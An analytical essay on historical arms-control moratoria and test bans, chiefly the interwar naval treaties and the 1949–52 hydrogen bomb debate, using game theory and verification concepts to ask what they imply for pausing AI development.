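# Historical moratoria and test bans: when rival powers honored them, when they exploited them, and what this shows about pausing AI

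## What restraint between rivals means, and how to tell whether it was exploited

Several times in roughly the past hundred years, governments, scientists and companies have stopped or limited work on a dangerous technology while a rival could still continue. People now cite these episodes when debating whether to pause the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Opponents of a pause say that a rival would cheat or use the time to get ahead. Supporters say that rivals have made such agreements before and kept them. Both sides can find examples in the same decades. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, cites past Soviet violations. It also notes that the United States kept to the limits of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, until it expired in February 2026, although Russia had violated the treaty and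 suspended it in 2023. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, reports that the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, with American verification.

### Promises, limits and checks

Restraint is unilateral when one party holds back without a matching promise from its rival, and mutual when rivals hold back together, by treaty or by matching declarations. Debates about pausing AI often confuse the two. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, the supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause while the opponent keeps denouncing a unilateral one. A rival that has promised nothing cannot break its word by carrying on, so a historical case in which one side stopped alone is little evidence of whether both would have kept an agreement.

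A moratorium is a declared, temporary halt to an activity. Simon Cleobury, an arms control specialist, wrote in 2024 for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, that moratoria are politically but not legally binding. A state can revoke one at any time, and few include any means of checking compliance. He points out that a nuclear test would reveal a breach, but secret preparations for a test, made with the intention of revoking the moratorium later, might go undetected. He also argues that the longer states refrain, the more political damage a state would suffer by being the first to resume. A treaty limit is a legally binding cap or ban whose text defines what it covers. Only some treaty limits include inspection.

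Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping its promise. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a report for the US Congress, divides it into five parts. Treaty language defines what is permitted. Monitoring collects data, from outside with satellites and radar or from inside with inspectors and sensors. Analysts use the data to work out what the other side is doing. Political leaders then evaluate whether this violates the treaty and, if it does, decide how to respond. Woolf calls the evaluation essentially political, because treaty texts can be unclear and the data nearly always leave some doubt. The preface to a 1985 book on verification by Allan Krass says that quarrels about verification inside governments often conceal a quarrel about whether arms control is desirable at all, so someone who calls a limit unverifiable may have a technical objection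 or may simply not want the limit.

### Five outcomes

A party that has promised restraint can do five things with the promise.

| Outcome | What the party does | What its rival can see |
|---|---|---|
| Honored | Keeps the promise and makes no special preparation to leave it | Nothing amiss |
| Hedged | Keeps the promise while preparing to resume quickly | Perhaps staff, sites or equipment in readiness |
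| Circumvented | Obeys the letter of the limit and moves the competition to something it does not cover | Often the new activity itself |
| Openly abandoned | Announces that it is leaving, or resumes in plain view | The departure |
| Secretly breached | Breaks the promise and conceals it | Little, until intelligence or an insider reveals it |

One party may do several of these in turn, for instance by hedging for years and then leaving. If it leaves fast enough to gain an advantage before its rival can respond, that is a breakout, and hedging makes this possible. But a cautious party also hedges when it fears that the other side will leave. The two motives look alike from outside, because a test site kept ready as insurance looks the same as one kept ready for a planned breakout.

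### When a breach is exploitation

A party exploits restraint when it gains a relative advantage because its rival held back, whether by breach, hedging or circumvention. Proof that the party broke its promise is therefore not enough to show exploitation. The party must also have gained something it would not have gained if both sides had continued.

Suppose one laboratory is two years ahead of another, and both promise to stop for a year, but the follower secretly keeps working. If its work goes well, the lead is down to one year when the pause ends. Had both kept working at the same pace, the lead would still be two years, so the follower has gained a year from the leader's restraint. If the secret work leads nowhere, the lead is still two years, and the follower has breached the pause without exploiting it. Now suppose the follower was the faster of the two and would have closed half a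 year of the gap without a pause. With the leader stopped, it closes a year and a half. An observer who compares only the lead before and after will attribute the whole gain to the pause, though half a year of it would have come anyway. The outcome should be compared with how the race would have gone without the pause, which historians can only estimate.

(Where the rival made no promise, the same comparison still applies. What it measures then is the price of unilateral restraint.)

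Arms control officials have long worked with a version of this distinction. Hafemeister quotes the test that the negotiator Paul Nitze proposed for the INF Treaty: verification is effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation." Under this test, a breach that brings no benefit need not be detected. In 1993 the US government listed six Soviet violations of the treaty, among them two missiles still at a base from which the Soviets should have removed them. Hafemeister judged that none of the six was militarily significant and attributed most of them to sloppiness. The government also listed a more serious "probable" violation, 72 undeclared missiles in three Eastern European countries. Hafemeister's verdict is not neutral, because he had worked on treaties for the Senate committee that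 demanded the list, and he thought well of those treaties. But even the 72 missiles are few compared with the 1,846 destroyed.

The State Department made a similar argument before the Senate voted on New START. According to The Washington Times (2010), a classified report stated that the benefit to Russia of cheating or breakout "would appear to be questionable", given the size of American nuclear forces. The senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked why, in that case, anyone should spend time and money negotiating a treaty that Moscow was expected to violate. The question is fair, and the State Department had an interest in defending the treaty. A large margin of safety makes cheating harmless, but it also makes limiting the other side less valuable.

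A second difficulty with overlooking small breaches is that they can add up. James Baker, as Secretary of State, accepted Nitze's test in 1992 but added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. Seriousness is defined differently in law. Ifft, in a working paper for Deep Cuts, an arms control project, cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a "material breach" is one that affects a treaty's object and purpose. That definition does not measure what a state gained, so it may cover a breach that yielded nothing and miss a circumvention that broke no rule but yielded a great deal.

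### Two games

Whether a party is tempted to exploit its rival depends on what it would gain. Game theorists use two simple models to distinguish when a party is tempted from when it isn't. In each, two parties choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. The numbers represent how much each party values the result, with the row party's value first. Only their ranking matters for now.

Prisoner's dilemma:

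| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Race | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stag hunt:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is each party's first choice, and the only reason to race is fear that the other will. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off after a rabbit.

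With the numbers above, a party does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in three. If being left behind is a disaster, so that the payoff for holding back alone is −4 instead of 0, the chance must exceed five in seven. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) makes this point, arguing that the cost of being exploited does more than anything else to keep states from cooperating. A state that can't survive being cheated will act on the first ambiguous sign, where a more secure state could wait to see what its rival does.

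It matters a good deal which of the games the parties believe they are in. In a stag hunt, reassurance and inspection can be enough, since nobody wants to cheat a rival who is really holding back. In a single prisoner's dilemma reassurance is useless or worse: a party that is certain of its rival's restraint still does better by racing. Jervis adds that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a state content today will be content later. (Those who argue that an AI race could destroy its winner are in effect arguing that it is a stag hunt.)

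People can also settle the matter without noticing. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about a railway to Seistan, near the Persian–Afghan border. Nicholson reasoned that if only Britain built one, Britain would gain a defensive advantage; if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one; and if both did, they would have spent a good deal of money and be neither better nor worse off. He concluded that building was the better choice, but he never considered the case in which neither country built.

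### How quickly cheating must come to light

Rivals rarely face the choice only once. When they face it repeatedly, restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a party that cheats today can expect its rival to race tomorrow. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, calls the weight of these later rounds the shadow of the future. The threat works only if the rival finds out about the cheating. The detection lag is the time between the start of a violation and the point when the rival is sure enough to respond, and one can calculate how long it can be before restraint fails.

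T is the payoff for cheating alone, R for mutual restraint and P for a mutual race. The discount factor, d, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next period, as in the textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, which uses the same four payoffs for two firms bidding on projects. At d = 0.9, such a game lasts ten rounds on average. Each party holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and from then on it always races.

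A party that keeps its promise receives R in every period. Discounted to the present, that is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A party that cheats receives T for the k periods before its rival responds, and P in every period after that. This is worth

T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + d^k P/(1 − d).

Restraint holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − d^k(T − P), and rearranging gives the condition:

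d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, as in the first table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. With d = 0.9, d^6 is about 0.53 and d^7 is about 0.48, so detection within six periods sustains restraint and detection after seven does not. Keeping the promise has a total value of 30, compared with about 28.7 for cheating for six periods and about 30.9 for cheating for seven. A period can be a month or a year, as long as d is set to match.

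The result moves quite a lot when the inputs do:

| Change from the worked case | Right-hand side | Longest lag that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Cheating alone pays more (T = 6) | 0.60 | 4 periods |
| Mutual restraint is worth less (R = 2) | 0.75 | 2 periods |
| Parties care less about the future (d = 0.8) | 0.50 | 3 periods |
| Parties care more about the future (d = 0.95) | 0.50 | 13 periods |

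The condition has to hold for each party separately. An agreement that gives one side 4 and the other 2 will last only if the side with 2 expects its own cheating to be discovered within two periods. The formula covers only the temptation to cheat, so it leaves out the loss to the party that gets cheated. That loss determines whether a party dares to enter the agreement and how nervous it is once inside.

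With no lag, the left-hand side is 1 and cheating is never worthwhile. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, came close to this in the laboratory by pairing subjects anonymously for 60 seconds at a time and letting them switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, with payoffs accruing continuously. In most versions of the game, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent. Governments are slower. After the first suspicious photograph, they still have to analyze the evidence, argue over what it proves, and respond, and Ifft thinks the response has probably been the weakest part of verification regimes. Under New START, the United States knew of the Russian violations and kept observing the limits, so discovery alone did not bring the penalty assumed in the calculation.

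A known end date also causes trouble because, as Game Theory 101's *Perhaps repeated interactions can solve the prisoner’s dilemma…* explains, the conflict both sides expect at the end undermines cooperation now. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides expect it then. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. If cheating takes k periods to detect, the problem is worse, because cheating that begins within k periods of the end goes unpunished. A moratorium with a published expiry date runs this risk unless the parties think it may well be renewed.

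Fearon argues that a long "shadow of the future", in which rivals give heavy weight to future payoffs, makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. Each side has more reason to hold out for better terms when those terms will bind it for decades.

All of this assumes that, after discovery, the rival can cancel the cheater's lead by going back to racing. The formula gives the cheater P from then on, the payoff of a mutual race in which neither side has a head start. That may be roughly right for a stock of missiles. But if a head start can grow into a permanent advantage, the later periods no longer penalize the cheater, and even a short lag may be too long. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on hardware controls for AI chips, therefore replace the number of periods with the probability that the first to cheat wins the whole race, which fast detection may reduce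 to about even odds.

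## The naval treaties of 1922–1936

Between the world wars the leading naval powers limited their fleets by treaty, first at Washington in 1922 and then at London in 1930 and 1936. In 1921 three of them were racing to build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) reports that the United States was building seven battleships and six battlecruisers, Britain had four large ships under way, and Japan had just launched the Mutsu, then the largest battleship in the world.

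Each government had reasons to stop. Britain was short of money after the war. Japan's capital fleet was 55 percent the size of America's, but its national output was only 18 percent as large, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, recognized this disadvantage. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he accepted a limit on Japan's fleet because the Americans would have to shrink theirs. President Warren Harding knew that the others feared American shipyards. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he told his Secretary of State that if polite talk failed, "we'll say 'God damn you, it's a race!'"

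### The Washington Treaty

US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by proposing specific cuts. The United States would give up 30 ships, 15 of them under construction, totalling 846,000 tons. In return, Britain would give up 23 ships (583,000 tons) and Japan 25 that it had built, begun or planned (449,000 tons). Arms Control Wonk (2012), which collected these figures, puts the final American reduction at 771,000 tons.

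The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these totals:

| | Capital ships kept (tons) | Capital ships, eventual ceiling (tons) | Aircraft carriers, ceiling (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,850 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 558,950 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 221,170 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
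| Italy | 182,800 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

(The American and British figures in the first column include two new ships each. The French and Italian ones are in metric tons.)

The eventual ceilings for the United States, Britain and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches, and apart from a few listed exceptions, no signatory could begin building one until November 1931. Owners of surplus ships had six months to remove their guns, ammunition and fire-control gear and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. The three powers also agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, so an American fleet sailing west would have no strong base near Japan. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, writes that the intention was to leave each signatory strong enough to defend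 itself but uncertain of victory if it attacked.

The parties promised to tell each other the dates, dimensions and displacement of replacement ships, but the treaty provided no inspectors. It would run until the end of 1936 and then continue until two years after one party gave notice.

### What the London treaties added

The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, extended the building holiday through 1936. The United States also removed three more capital ships from its battle line, Britain five and Japan one. This left the United States and Britain with fifteen each and Japan with nine, an exact 5:5:3 ratio.

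For the first time, these three powers also capped their smaller warships. Japan had sought 70 percent of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, which carried 8-inch guns, but got 60 percent, or 108,400 tons against 180,000. It got about 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. The United States also promised to delay its last three heavy cruisers, completing the first of them no earlier than 1936 and the other two later. While it had only the other fifteen, at 10,000 tons each, Japan's allowance would equal 72 percent of American heavy cruiser tonnage. France and Italy did not accept these limits, and an "escalator clause" let the three powers increase their tonnage if construction by a country outside the limits threatened them.

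This compromise did lasting damage in Tokyo. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how opposition to naval limitation grew within the Naval General Staff. The conflict over the London treaty turned violent in November 1930, when an ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had pushed the treaty through. Over the next few years, opponents of limitation gained control of the navy.

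The 1936 treaty was much weaker. Japan walked out of the conference in January 1936, leaving the United States, Britain and France to sign. They dropped the limits on total tonnage but kept limits on the size of each ship, along with a system for exchanging information about construction. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* sets out the system's aims. The limit for battleships stayed at 35,000 tons and the maximum gun size fell to 14 inches, but the signatories could return to 16 inches if a Washington power refused to join, as Japan did. Britain, in a hurry, had already committed its new King George V class to 14-inch guns, while the Americans could still change their design to fit 16-inch ones.

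### Where the competition went

The Washington conference deliberately left the numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines unlimited. Naval Gazing (2018) recounts that Britain, which believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, refused the proposed limits on their number. Britain also wanted to ban submarines but failed, mainly because France resisted. Each cruiser was limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and designers made those limits their targets. The London treaty later allowed the United States eighteen heavy cruisers, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve, and all three built their full number.

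This was circumvention, but all three did it, so it is hard to say that any one of them was exploited. The same goes for aircraft carriers. The U.S. Navy notes that in 1922 the powers had nearly filled their battleship allowances but used little of their carrier allowances, and the treaty let each convert two hulls it would otherwise have to scrap. The Americans turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the Lexington and the Saratoga. Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Ernest May recalls in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer that the political scientist Hedley Bull later drew a lesson from this for nuclear talks, that limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines. Aircraft improved every year. The powers had restricted what navies could build but not the underlying technology, a point that Lamberth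 and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* makes about several arms agreements of the period.

Japan also exploited the treaties' definitions. The Washington Treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so the Japanese navy planned the Ryūjō, a carrier of about 8,000 tons that would not count against its allowance. The London treaty of 1930 closed this loophole by extending the definition to any carrier "whatever its displacement", but it exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan built torpedo boats just under that size and armed them like much larger ships. One of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in 1934, and most of her crew drowned. *Empire's Navy*, a New Zealand newspaper report of January 1935 held by Papers Past, describes her as barely a third the size of a British destroyer, with guns and torpedoes of about the same weight.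 Japan then had to rebuild many ships to make them stable, which took considerable time and added considerable weight.

Japan gained more by hedging. In the mid-1930s the navy laid down fast submarine tenders that it could quickly convert into light carriers, and it converted them after the treaties expired. It also kept the battleship Hiei, which the London treaty let it retain as a training ship after removing one turret, much of her side armour and most of her boilers. Once the limits ended, the navy rebuilt her as a fast battleship, which cost less than replacing a scrapped ship would have. Britain had kept the Iron Duke on the same terms but left her disarmed.

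Between the wars, navies could also modernise their old battleships, but only within strict limits. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* explains that these limits hurt because navies were used to updating their major ships constantly. The Washington rules allowed up to 3,000 extra tons per ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. They did not cover new engines, so Japan could make its old ships much faster.

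### Overweight ships, and who knew

Outright breaches mostly took the form of false weights. The limits used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The approximate figures that naval historians now give are well above what several governments declared:

| Ships | Declared (tons) | Actual, approximately (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Mogami-class cruisers | 8,500 | 11,000 |
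| Italy, Zara-class cruisers | 10,000 | 11,700 |
| Italy, Littorio-class battleships | 35,000 | Over 40,000 |
| Germany, Admiral Hipper-class cruisers | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Germany, Scharnhorst-class battleships | 26,000 | 32,000 |
| Germany, Bismarck-class battleships | 35,000 | 42,000 |
| United States, Lexington-class carriers | 33,000 | 36,000 |

The US Navy justified the American excess by stretching a clause that allowed 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack when existing ships were reconstructed. Other American and British ships tended to be under the limit. The first American heavy cruisers were some 900 tons under because their designers had been so careful about weight, and Britain's two new battleships of the 1920s were about 1,000 tons under.

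Japan understated the weight of its four Mogami-class cruisers by a total of about 10,000 tons, a tenth of its whole allowance for light cruisers. It had almost used up its tonnage for heavy cruisers, so it built the Mogamis as light cruisers, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns on mountings that could later be replaced with 8-inch ones. The navy fitted the bigger guns in 1939 and 1940. The United States and Britain could respond without knowing the ships' true weight because they knew about the fifteen guns. They built large light cruisers of their own, the American Brooklyn class and the British Town class.

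A shipyard can hide part of a battleship's weight, though it can't easily hide the ship itself. A cruiser 200 metres long and 20 metres wide covers about 2,800 square metres of water, allowing for the taper at bow and stern, so another 2,500 tons lowers it by less than 90 centimetres. A full load of fuel can make almost as much difference. An observer on the quay would need to know the exact shape of the hull and how full the tanks were before accusing anyone of a violation.

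Britain learned by luck that Italy had exceeded the displacement limit. In August 1936 an explosion damaged the Italian cruiser Gorizia, and she put into Gibraltar, a British base, for repairs (Destinations Journey, *Gorizia on May 5, 1938*). Dockyard officers reportedly estimated her displacement and found it well over the limit. Britain made no public protest. The Gorizia had by then been in service for almost five years, and the treaty had four months left.

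The British knew less about Japan. Their chief source was the naval attaché in Tokyo, and the Japanese restricted his visits. In a letter of May 1936, published by History Commons, the Admiralty, the British naval ministry, proposed restricting Japanese officers in Britain to the same degree. Experts could tell from the guns alone that Japanese ships carried too much for their declared size. They could not tell how far the ships exceeded that size, and they had no way to find out under a treaty without inspectors. The Admiralty did worse at judging German ships. The Germans supplied dimensions to match the Bismarck's declared 35,000 tons, and British experts largely accepted the figure.

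### The ships that America did not build

For most of the treaty years the United States built less than it was allowed to, which was legal but was the largest departure from the limits. Japan, meanwhile, kept close to its ceilings. The United States started no destroyers for about a decade before 1932. When the Washington Treaty expired, it had about 80,000 tons of aircraft carriers in service, roughly Japan's whole allowance, out of the 135,000 tons it was permitted. Congress did not authorise a fleet of full treaty strength until the Vinson–Trammell Act of March 1934, and the navy expected to complete the programme in 1942, six years after the limits had ended.

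British governments also held down naval spending. Until 1932 they planned on the assumption that there would be no great war for the next ten years. The differences between the fleets in 1936 therefore reflect both the treaty limits and the reluctance of elected governments to pay for ships that the treaties allowed.

### Germany's evasion and the agreement of 1935

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 had imposed limits on defeated Germany, allowing it six old battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. It banned submarines and naval aircraft and capped replacement battleships at 10,000 tons. In 1922 German shipbuilders, with money from the navy, set up a design office in the Netherlands. The office designed submarines for foreign customers, and German crews tested some of them. One boat built in Finland served as the model for Germany's first new coastal type.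 German engineers thus kept up expertise that the treaty should have ended, without putting a submarine in the German fleet that would have revealed what they were doing.

The former Allies knew a good deal about Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles but did little, partly because many people in Britain had come to think the treaty too harsh, and partly because enforcing it would have meant a new confrontation. In 1927 a Berlin newspaper exposed the German navy's hidden funds, and a minister and the head of the navy eventually lost their jobs. The last Allied inspectors left Germany that same year. In April 1935 German officials told the British naval attaché that they were building twelve submarines.

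Two months later Britain made the breach lawful by signing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935, without consulting France. The agreement allowed Germany a fleet up to 35 percent the size of Britain's, and 45 percent in submarines, with a right to claim equality in submarines. Germany commissioned its first new submarine eleven days after the signing, which was possible only because it had prepared the parts beforehand. It had also laid the keels of two battleships, the Scharnhorst and the Gneisenau, before the agreement.

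The historian Joseph Maiolo, whose work inspired the account of interwar diplomacy in Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*, argues that British planners expected Germany to rearm anyway. In his reading, they wanted it to use its steel for a conventional fleet of battleships and cruisers, which the Royal Navy could beat, rather than a fleet of submarines and raiders, which could starve Britain. This is kinder to the Admiralty than the usual judgement that Britain rewarded Germany for cheating.

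Germany spent heavily on large ships and had only 57 submarines when war began in September 1939. It had not reached the 35 percent limit in surface ships either, because its yards could not build that fast, but Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939 anyway. Germany understated the combined size of its four newest battleships by about 25,000 tons, nearly the declared size of another Scharnhorst, though it never reached the ceiling this evaded. Germany mainly gained time from breaking Versailles, because experienced designers and ready-made parts let it start building submarines at once.

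### Japan leaves

On 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Treaty at the end of 1936. It did so openly and lawfully, giving its rivals two years' warning.

In October 1934, before Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Treaty, its Naval General Staff secretly asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns. The treaty banned building or acquiring such a ship but allowed design work, so Japan was hedging rather than breaching it. The first of the class, the Yamato, came to about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. Workers laid her keel behind screens in November 1937, ten months after the treaty ended, and the navy disguised the calibre of her guns in its own documents. The planners reasoned that any American ship able to match her would be too wide for the locks of the Panama Canal, so the United States would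 have to choose between matching her and moving its battle fleet quickly between the oceans.

Formal exchanges of information had stopped. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament in June 1937 that Japan was no longer a party to any treaty that required them (Papers Past, *Naval Intentions*). In February 1938 Britain, the United States and France demanded that Japan disclose its building plans. Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*, a press report of that week, called the British note "virtually an ultimatum". Japan refused, and within months the three invoked the escalator clause and raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. Britain still told Italy in December that it would not exceed 40,000 tons unless another European country did (Auckland Star, *Naval Treaty*, 1938).

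The three acted on Japan's refusal to answer, without knowing the Yamato's true size. The secrecy may have kept the United States from building a ship of the same size, but it did not stop the Americans from building faster.

### Did the limits weaken the democracies?

The charge is that Britain and the United States kept to the limits, felt safe, and so rearmed too late. The introduction to Goldstein and Maurer puts it bluntly: because of the Washington regime the two countries did not rearm quickly enough in the 1930s. The political scientist Robert Kaufman, in a 1990 book on American naval limitation, placed much of the damage inside the democracies, where the treaties gave politicians a respectable reason not to build. Others reply that the treaties restrained a country that was willing to pay for ships better than they restrained countries that were not. The building record, in capital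 ships, looks like this:

| | Under construction or planned, which Hughes proposed to stop in 1921 | Begun between the treaty's signing and 1936 | Begun 1937–1941 | Of these, completed as battleships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Britain | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Japan | 15 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

For the 1920s, the claim that the treaties disarmed America is weak. Congress would not fund even the cruisers and carriers that the treaties allowed, so it would probably not have paid for all the battleships of 1921 or for strong bases on the Pacific islands. If Japan had kept building without limits while America held back, the Japanese fleet might well have passed three-fifths of American strength. But Japan could hardly have sustained its 1921 plans either. Its navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget, and Katō had accepted limits because he thought Japan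 would lose an all-out race. The treaty therefore restrained whichever country would have tried harder to build, which in the 1920s was more likely Japan.

The charge is stronger for the years after 1934. Japan had given notice that it would leave the treaty and Germany was rearming openly, but Britain and the United States could not begin a new battleship until January 1937. Britain laid down two on the first day of that month. Neither was ready before the end of 1940, and until then the Royal Navy fought the war with no battleship newer than 1927. Because it honored the limits, Britain had also lost skilled workers and much of its capacity to make armour plate and heavy gun mountings during the long building holiday, and new funding could not restore these at once. Japan's yards declined less because they had stayed busy building cruisers, converting ships and rebuilding old ones.

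Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation*, concludes that the treaties did not stop naval rivalry, but let Britain give up its supremacy to the United States with little friction. He attributes their collapse to gaps in the regions and technologies they covered. Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, puts more weight on politics. She argues that the 1922 bargain worked because the powers also settled their disputes in East Asia, and that later conferences negotiated over tonnage after that settlement had begun to fail. I think her explanation fits Japan better, since the quarrel over Manchuria came before Japan's notice of withdrawal.

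The years after 1936 come closest to showing how an unrestricted race would have gone. The United States completed ten new battleships to Japan's two, and by the end of the war it had commissioned seventeen large Essex-class carriers. War accounts for much of that, but Congress had ordered a huge expansion in July 1940, seventeen months before Pearl Harbor. The Japanese officers who had rejected 60 percent of American tonnage as a humiliation therefore ended up with a far worse ratio.

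In 1941 Japanese naval planners put their fleet at about 70 percent of the American one and expected the ratio to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. This forecast helps explain why the navy preferred to fight that winter rather than wait, though not why Japan wanted an empire in Asia or found the American oil embargo of 1941 intolerable. The historian Stephen Pelz argued that the failed conference of 1935–1936 began the race that led to Pearl Harbor.

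## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949–1952

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union held back from building the hydrogen bomb. American scientists proposed restraint in 1949 and again in 1952, and their government rejected both proposals. Arguments that cite this case are therefore counterfactual, since they depend on how Stalin would have answered an offer he never received.

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium (fission). A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse. Its main fuel is cheap, and a designer can keep adding more of it. In 1949 nobody knew how to build one. Whether to develop one became an urgent question on 23 September, when President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Twelve days later Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission,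 urged his colleagues to pursue the hydrogen bomb, which Americans then called the "Super", with an effort as large as the wartime bomb project if necessary.

### What the scientists advised

The Commission turned to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), who met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. Eight of the nine members attended, and none would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super. They supported other work on nuclear weapons, asking for more fissile material, more atomic bombs for battlefield use, and work on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes the fission more efficient. They thought the Super had a better than even chance of success within five years.

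The majority objected to the Super's destructive power. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. (Area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy gives a hundredfold increase in area.) They wrote that using one would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, concluded that the United States should never produce a Super, whatever the Soviet Union did. They acknowledged that the Russians might build one, but argued that American work would not deter them. If the Russians used a Super, the six wrote, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. They hoped to limit war "by example".

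The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted Truman to declare the weapon wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought it "highly probable" that the United States could detect another country's test even without inspectors. They too thought the United States could answer a breach with its atomic stockpile. They did not say whether the American pledge would stand if Moscow refused to join, but the main report records that some members wanted it to depend on the Soviet response. Galison and Bernstein (1989) write in *In Any Light* that Fermi had reluctantly concluded that America must build the weapon if the Soviets did. They also show that these opinions were unsettled, since Fermi had been urging work on the Super from early 1947 until that October.

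The majority proposed unilateral restraint, under which the Soviet Union would have lost nothing by going ahead. Fermi and Rabi proposed mutual restraint, and Fermi thought a Soviet test would bring the Americans back into the race.

### Truman's decision

The five commissioners split three to two against the programme, and Truman referred the question to a committee of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, reconstructed what followed in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable and that American abstention would not prevent one. Acheson asked Oppenheimer and Conant why Moscow should follow an American example. In Bundy's judgement, neither man gave a solid reason.

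The committee met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." He announced the decision to go ahead that same day.

Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. A yes settled the matter only if no agreement could affect whether they chose to build one, and nobody had presented the Fermi–Rabi proposal to him as an option. He overlooked the same box in the table that Nicholson had overlooked when considering the Seistan railway. Secrecy contributed to this oversight, because the scientists kept their advice confidential while supporters of the Super lobbied, and Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could start.

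### The standstill proposal of 1952

In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, and the government scheduled a test for 1 November 1952. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, believed the test would end the last chance to keep the world free of thermonuclear weapons. He took his case to Acheson and also sat on a State Department disarmament panel, with Oppenheimer as chairman and Bundy as secretary. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) also list Allen Dulles of the CIA as a member. The panel urged the government to postpone the test and explore an agreement with Moscow that neither side would conduct one.

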